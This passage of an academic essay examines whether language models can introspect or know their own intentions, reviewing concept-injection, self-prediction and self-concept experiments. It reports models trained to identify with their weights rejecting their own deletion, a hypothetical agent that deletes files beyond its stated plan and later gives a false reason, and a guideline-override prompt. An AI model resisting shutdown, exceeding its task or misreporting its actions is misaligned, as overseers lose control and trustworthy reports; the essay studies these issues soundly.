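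Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high one it picks unlikely tokens more often. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer through the sentence, so the self-report meets their definition.

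Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that someone who learns she has a fever by reading a thermometer hasn't introspected. They define introspection in AI as a process that gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four GPT and Gemini models, run at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2, to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same instruction and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

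The two definitions correspond to different views of how people know themselves. Comșa and Shanahan say theirs fits accounts on which people apply their theory of mind to themselves, and Ryle would not have objected to a model that learns about itself from its own sentences. Song and colleagues require the kind of advantage that an inner monitor would provide. Their experiment shows that the models they tested lacked this advantage for temperature, but temperature is a poor test case because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. It therefore doesn't affect the activations until the model processes the chosen tokens as input. A model could fail this test and still be able to detect its own activations.

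### Predicting one's own answers

An earlier experiment seemed to show privileged access. In 2024, Felix Binder and his colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases, typically a detail such as the second character of their output to a given prompt. Each model predicted itself better than other models did, even when the others were trained on the same facts about its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

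In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that a model may predict itself well just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A woman's identical twin might predict her choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her mind. A model's predictions about itself should therefore be compared with those of a model as similar to it as possible. The 21 open models they tested included some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

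They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, and measured each model's preference directly from its probabilities:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model B. They found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method, but the two methods agreed only weakly about individual pairs. They also found no privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting words.

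This result is good evidence against assuming that a model's opinions about sentences reveal its internal probabilities. It would count more heavily against self-detection if the model had been asked about its own probabilities. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, which a model can answer well by drawing on what grammar books say, much as in Moran's outward-looking method.

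### Habits acquired in training

Other researchers have given models a new tendency and then asked about it. Jan Betley and his colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, and the models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure. Lindsey thinks the models must have had access to their own internals to give these answers, since the conversation contained no choices from which to infer the tendency.

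A simpler mechanism than introspection might explain why a model describes itself as risk-seeking. Training that makes a model favour risky options may also make it more likely to produce words about risk, including when asked about itself. Lindsey reports a later study in which the risk-seeking behaviour came from a single pattern added to the activations, and the model could still describe the behaviour. He sees this as a sign of introspection, but the pattern might have affected choices and descriptions separately, as in the example of "love".

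Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and their colleagues (2025) obtained a result that is harder to explain this way. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options according to randomly generated weights, like the a and b in Helen's scores for job applicants. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. A general push towards one topic wouldn't produce a set of correct weights. Still, the models had learned from examples of choices, and might have learned a description of the chooser along with the habit of choosing that way. One could check by training a second model on the same choices, presented as somebody else's, and seeing whether it reported the weights equally well.

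*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites this study, and work by Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) on training models to explain their own computations, as evidence that models can learn to report internal states. Whether they do so through privileged access is still disputed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examines reports of simple signals inside a model and takes no position on models without special training. It proposes training a separate model to predict the first model's reports, which would provide the missing observer.

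Even a successful report of this kind describes how the model tends to choose rather than what it was about to do on a particular occasion, so it is closer to knowing that one is patient than to stating an intention.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiments concern particular occasions. Anthropic announced them in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. His method, concept injection, starts from the activations a model has just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about bread." He subtracts the average activations for requests about other words, which leaves a pattern that roughly represents bread. He then adds the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processes something else:

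new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

Normally, the text and the model's settings determine its activations, so it is hard to tell whether a report draws on the activations or on a fresh reading of the text. An injection solves this problem by changing the activations without changing the text.

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

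The rule about order excludes cases where a model learns about the injection from its own words. In one trial with "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then wrote the word in the middle of a sentence about its normal state. It remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. Carruthers would see this as a case of learning what one thinks by hearing oneself say it. In another trial, the model denied detecting an injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model wrote about the concept without answering the question, or produced nonsense.

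Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the models more likely to say "yes". He repeated them with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the models didn't say yes more often. The injection might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and it might have claimed to detect a thought only as a way to do so. To test this, he told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

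On this evidence, Opus 4.1 sometimes has information about its activations that nobody could get from the text. This is a form of privileged access, but it is unreliable and concerns a state that never arises in normal use. The results also depend heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognized the injected concept.

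### Something, but perhaps not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 54 per cent of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32 per cent. Neither model did so without an injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14 per cent of trials for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama.

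Most wrong guesses were common, concrete words. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognized the injected concept, one would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Wrong guesses also came early in the reply, after about 12 words, while correct ones could take 40 or more. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it nearly as often as before but mentioned the concept less often at the later layers. They conclude that these models detect only that something is unusual, and that either the injection then pushes them towards the right word as they write or they make one up.

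In their controls, an injection at many layers made Qwen almost as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it seems to detect some of them, but part of its apparent success comes from a tendency to answer yes to strange questions like these.

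*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how detection works, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent check. According to the paper, some features in the later layers normally promote the answer "no". Injected patterns activate earlier features that suppress these later ones, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the injected concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

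Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about as often in trials with one as in trials without one, where it did so 42 per cent of the time. In another model, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections appeared after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Assistant training can also hide this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests from Gemma, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests.

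The mechanism is rather like Armstrong's scanner but not much like Nichols and Stich's monitor, which would pass on a state's content. A monitor that could report only that something was unusual would not help Anna, whose colleagues want to know which name she was about to say.

### A word the model didn't choose

Anna is also asked about an earlier state, as a model is in *Latent Introspection* (2026). The researchers injected concepts into an open model, Qwen-32B, only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and asked it about them afterwards. The model's probabilities still carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, while perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model without the model recognizing them as effects on itself.

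One of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to testing whether a model remembers an intention. He gave a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to say the first word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

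Lindsey then repeated the experiment but injected the concept of bread while the model processed the sentence, before the planted word. Opus 4.1 said more often that it had meant to say "bread". It sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, much as people do in choice-blindness experiments. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread after the planted word, while the model processed his question, the model was no more likely to accept the word.

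The written conversation was the same with and without the injection, so an observer reading it would have no reason to change her answer. The model's answer must therefore depend partly on its earlier activations. But that dependence doesn't make the answer more accurate. Lindsey wrote the word in both cases, so if the question is whether the model produced it, the injection turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

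Lindsey's interpretation resembles the inner-observation view. He calls a model's next-token predictions its "intentions" because they determine what it says in its own replies. When he asks about "bread", the model can look up what it had predicted at that point and compare it with the word in the conversation. Without the injection, the two don't match, and the model calls the word an accident. With it, the model finds what looks like a plan to say "bread". On this reading, the model is right to check its earlier predictions, but the injection has tampered with them, like a forged note in Anna's handwriting.

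A defender of self-interpretation can explain the result without any stored plan. The injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread. When asked about its intention, the model would then infer that "bread" was a natural response to the sentence as it had registered it. An observer would reason the same way about someone who had just read a sentence about a bakery. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence correctly after an injection, but a model could do so and still associate the sentence with bread. Carruthers's theory allows for private evidence of this kind, such as mental images, so the model could be inferring its intention even if it has evidence that an observer lacks.

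A separate experiment complicates the inner-observation reading. Lindsey gave the same instruction and the same kind of injection but let the model answer for itself. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the injected concept, while still being able to copy the sentence, when he injected it about two-thirds of the way through the layers. By Wittgenstein's test of what someone would have said if asked, the model was then often about to say "bread". Yet injections at that layer didn't make it accept the planted word. The injections that did worked best just over halfway through. So what makes a model ready to say a word can differ from what makes it claim later that it meant to. A defender of inner observation could answer that the earlier layer holds the plan, and that a later injection produces the word without a plan, as a jolt to the elbow can move an arm. That is possible, but Lindsey concludes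 only that models use different mechanisms for different tasks.

A variation on the experiment could help decide between the two readings. Lindsey took his patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about a word, so they probably combine the topic with a readiness to speak about it. Researchers could try to separate these by taking one pattern from a model that is reading about bread and another from a model that is about to say "bread" in an unrelated conversation. If only the second pattern made the model accept the planted word, that would favour the inner-observation view. If the first worked just as well, the model would seem to be judging whether the word fits.

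To reproduce Anna's situation more closely, researchers could interrupt a model in mid-sentence and compare its report of how the sentence will end with the endings it then writes. A good match wouldn't be enough to show that the model had detected its own intention, because it could infer a likely ending from the half-sentence. The researchers would also need to alter the activations during the first half, in a way that changed the ending but left no sign in the text, and see whether the report changed with it.

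## Whether an AI system's report can help make its intention what it is

A model that reports how its sentence will end may be detecting a plan or guessing from the words it has already produced. On a constitutive account of intention, the report could also help settle how the sentence will end.

This matters most for agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as running commands. Suppose Martin asks an agent to free some space on his firm's shared drive. Before starting, the agent writes, "I'll delete duplicate files and leave everything else alone." On a constitutive model, if a colleague said this, her saying it could help make it true that she intends it. Philosophers developed such accounts for people, so Wright and Paul might not accept applying them to Martin's agent.

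### Sincere, competent and often wrong

Wright holds that nobody who is sincere and understands what she is saying can be chronically unreliable about what she intends. A language model seems like a possible counterexample. It can explain the difference between wanting and intending, and apply both words correctly to characters in a novel. It may also have no instructions to mislead anyone, which is about as close as we can easily get to checking that it is sincere. Yet researchers might run Martin's agent a thousand times from the same starting point and find that it usually promises to delete only duplicates and then deletes other files too.

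The existing evidence is less direct than this imaginary result. Most studies of faithfulness show models misdescribing or leaving out the causes of their answers, and Wright doesn't claim that people have authority about causes. In the planted-word experiment, an injection led a model to say it had meant a word it hadn't written, but the model was reporting a past intention. A model could plausibly be chronically unreliable about what it presently intends, but this hasn't been established.

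If there were such a model, we could conclude that it has no attitudes of the relevant kind, or that Wright's claim isn't true of everything that has attitudes. (We could also deny that it is sincere or understands the word "intend", but we would need a better reason than the falsity of its reports.)

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, supports the first conclusion. He argues that language models lack the kind of agency needed to bear commitments, because they only turn inputs into outputs according to probabilities learned from data. He thinks their apparent intentionality is derived, roughly as a road sign's meaning comes from the people who use it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that models have some ability to represent themselves, but denies that this ability establishes that they intentionally follow rules or take part in giving and asking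 for reasons.

Others think models may have intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach the question by examining models' internal representations and dispositions to act. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss one such representation. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and then guided its choice of words. Beckmann and Butlin think this feature has some of the essential functions of an intention, because it comes before the action, directs it, and causes the outcome it represents. But Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, finds the evidence about agency and self-awareness in such systems "surprisingly inconclusive".

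If the rabbit feature is an intention, the second conclusion seems better. Researchers found the feature without asking the model what it intended. But if we ignored everything Anna said about her hopes and plans, we would have little basis for attributing any particular ones to her. A cat has intentions without avowing them, and it wouldn't lose them if someone fitted it with a device that described them badly. So Wright's claim may hold only for creatures we understand largely through what they say about themselves. He could reply that a feature guiding seven words is too slight to count as an intention, since we expect intentions to fit with a person's other attitudes and later conduct.

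### A plan that stays in the text

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's more demanding definition of intention as "choice with commitment". Agents with intentions track whether their attempts succeed and needn't intend every side effect they expect.

The sentence that Martin's agent wrote could help it do this, because the sentence stays in the text the model keeps reading. If a command fails, the agent can compare the result with its plan and try again. If it finds a file that is old but not a duplicate, the plan makes it more likely to leave the file alone.

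Writing the sentence may also settle which plan the agent intends. Suppose that, just before writing it, the model gave a probability of 60 per cent to deleting duplicates and 40 per cent to compressing old files. The software picked the first at random, and every later step built on it. Before the pick, there may have been no fact about which plan the agent was set on. The case resembles that of Paul's runner, who knows which way she will turn because she has just decided.

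Keshet would object that a random pick isn't a choice. A walker who tosses a coin to choose a path has decided to go by the result, and it is unclear what in the agent corresponds to that decision. The best candidate is what the agent does next. If it keeps to the plan when something goes wrong, the plan works as a commitment, however it arose.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, provide the closest evidence that self-description can shape conduct. They trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (its trained settings), its current running process, or its goal. They removed any statement of preference or intention from the training text. They described a proposal to end one of these things and asked the model whether to approve it. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the deletion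 of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 52 points for the running process and 8 points for the goal. The models often became more willing to give up things they hadn't learned to identify with, and they didn't become more resistant to change in general.

This shows that training a model to describe itself differently can change its choices, but not that stating a plan in conversation can, because Hao and Ho changed the models' settings, and that change may have produced both the new descriptions and the new choices.

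Even a plan that clearly guides the agent might only be a cause of what it does, as a note on the fridge can cause someone to buy milk. Suppose Martin secretly writes "I'll delete duplicate files" into the agent's side of the conversation. The model will read the same words as if it had written them itself, and will probably act the same way. If the written sentence is enough to give the agent an intention, then Martin has given it one. Otherwise, we need to explain what difference it makes when the agent writes the sentence itself.

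The most defensible answer is that the agent comes to have the intention as it takes up the plan in its later steps, whoever wrote the plan. Its own statement can then help settle what it intends, but no more than the same plan written by someone else could. Researchers could test whether the first person matters by giving some agents a plan as their own, beginning with "I", and others the same plan as another agent's. If agents kept to the plan more reliably in the first case, the self-ascription would have an effect beyond that of the plan's content.

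### Avowals learned from examples

The main argument against giving models' avowals any authority concerns where the words come from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traced how small language models learned to deny being conscious. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large collection of ordinary training text, but 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers later used to turn one of the models into an assistant.

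The finished assistant's denials also depended heavily on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 59 per cent of its answers to a plain question, and in 92 per cent when the prompt included a statement that it had no inner life. When Šekrst kept that statement but removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, denials fell from 92 to 49 per cent. When she told it to set its guidelines aside, it claimed to be conscious 76 per cent of the time.

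Šekrst proposes two conditions for treating a report as evidence of the state it describes. The report must be about the system that produces it, and the state must help produce the report. She recognizes that people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but says we have independent evidence that what they say depends on how they feel. She finds no such evidence for the models she studied. They had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and she asked them about consciousness, so her results don't show that larger agents misreport their plans.

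Her second condition also fits some reports better than others. If an agent explains why it deleted a file yesterday, its reason for deleting it should have helped produce the explanation. But if the agent is forming a plan now, then on a constitutive model, stating the plan helps produce the intention instead. Sensitivity to the prompt is also less worrying while the agent is forming a plan. It may plan to delete more when Martin sounds impatient, just as a colleague might. It would be worrying if his tone also changed what the agent said it had planned an hour earlier.

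The harder problem is that a model can fluently say "I'll leave everything else alone" whether or not anything will restrain its next command. If it breaks its word, it can apologize just as fluently. Bilgrami expects someone who fails to live up to a commitment to try to do better, but the model's apology is no evidence that it will try.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that in pure conversation, there is no strong distinction between what a model does and what it says. If it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement represents its belief. This makes the Default View hard to apply to a chatbot. Under that view, we should override an avowal when doing so makes better sense of the speaker's conduct. In Martin's case we have the files to go on, but a chatbot's conduct is almost entirely more statements.

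### Which subject is speaking

When Martin asks "Why did you delete it?", he assumes that whatever answers him also deleted the file. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the thread of a conversation, which can move between pieces of hardware. As Beckmann and Butlin explain his view, a thread can continue even if a different model takes over partway through.

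Beckmann and Butlin favour a narrower candidate, one model's processing of one conversation. The numerical values that a model carries forward as it writes can include a plan, such as the rabbit feature. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds almost identical values by processing the transcript again. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would build different values, and might plan for "habit" instead of "rabbit".

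A plan can therefore disappear when the model changes, unless it was written down. Suppose the service switches models overnight, and Martin asks his question in the morning. The new model can read the plan and the record of commands, and it may answer "I deleted it because it was a duplicate." On Chalmers's view, the answer comes from the same quasi-agent that deleted the file. But the new model has no more evidence than Martin would have from reading the same transcript, so being the same subject doesn't guarantee privileged access.

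The intention might instead belong to a character that the model portrays. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a folder's files. It became broadly malicious, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. They think such characters can be stable enough to be candidates for minds. If so, a destructive character could delete a file and, in the same conversation, a helpful one could explain the deletion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character's mind can be a pattern in the conversation rather than something inside the model. The pattern exists if attributing mental states to the character is an efficient way to predict its behaviour. The deletion would be part of that pattern, so the character couldn't escape responsibility for it just by giving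 a charming explanation.

Asking the model which of these it is won't help much, because training can change its answer. Before training, Hao and Ho's models accepted an identical copy as "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. After training, models that identified with their weights did so in 70 per cent of answers, while those that identified with their running process did so in none.

### What each view predicts

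The table applies the accounts of human self-knowledge to an agent's report of an earlier step. The predictions are inferences from those accounts. The last row adds the view that the agent has no attitudes.

| View | Report of a past step | What would make it more reliable | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner observation | Accurate if the agent detects a surviving trace of the step | Asking while the trace survives; training on reports checked against activations | Activations recorded during the step |
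| Self-interpretation | Similar to what an observer with the same evidence would say | A fuller record of commands and results | Evidence missing from that record |
| Judgement-dependence | A memory or reconstruction, which cannot settle what the agent intended earlier | Recording the agent's judgement about its plan before it acts | The earlier judgement and the conduct that followed |
| Default View | Acceptable unless rejecting it makes better sense of the agent, if the rule covers past steps | Closer agreement between what the agent says and does | The wider pattern of its statements and actions |
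| Knowing by deciding | Accurate if the agent decided for that reason and has retained this knowledge | Settling on the reason before acting, and keeping a record | Signs that it decided on other grounds or never decided |
| No attitudes | Possibly accurate about commands and causes, but not about an intention | Checking reports against logs and experiments | Logs, repeated runs and activations |

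### Asking why the file is gone

Suppose the agent has deleted a spreadsheet called "budget_copy", and Martin asks why. It answers, "I deleted it because it was a duplicate of the main budget." But the deleted file contained the only record of March's spending. The log shows that the agent listed the file names but never compared the contents.

The agent was wrong about the file, but it may still have been following its plan to delete only duplicates. If so, the mistake was in what it did, as with Anscombe's shopper, but its later explanation should change to fit what happened. The agent also need not have intended to lose the March figures, which was a side effect it hadn't foreseen.

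The log can also show when the supposed reason first appeared. If the agent wrote "this looks like a duplicate" before issuing the command, that remark may have guided the agent. If the remark appeared only after Martin's question, the agent may have looked at the name and suggested a plausible reason, as Martin could have done himself.

To test whether the name mattered, researchers could restore the drive and the earlier text, rename the file "budget_march", and run the agent again many times. If it now usually kept the file, the name probably mattered. If it deleted the file just as often, they could make the file smaller, in case the agent was removing whatever took up the most space. Ward has also worked on inferring intentions from behaviour, using a formal definition that connects an agent's intention with its reasons for a decision. Repeated runs show what the agent tends to do from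 a given starting point, but when the software picks tokens at random, they may not reveal exactly what happened in the run in which the agent deleted the file.

Whatever the tests show, the agent can't make its explanation true by endorsing it. The agent has more influence over what it does next. If it writes "From now on I'll compare the contents before deleting anything", that sentence can guide its later commands, and Martin can check whether it does. But if he starts a new conversation without saving the sentence, the agent may go back to judging files by their names.
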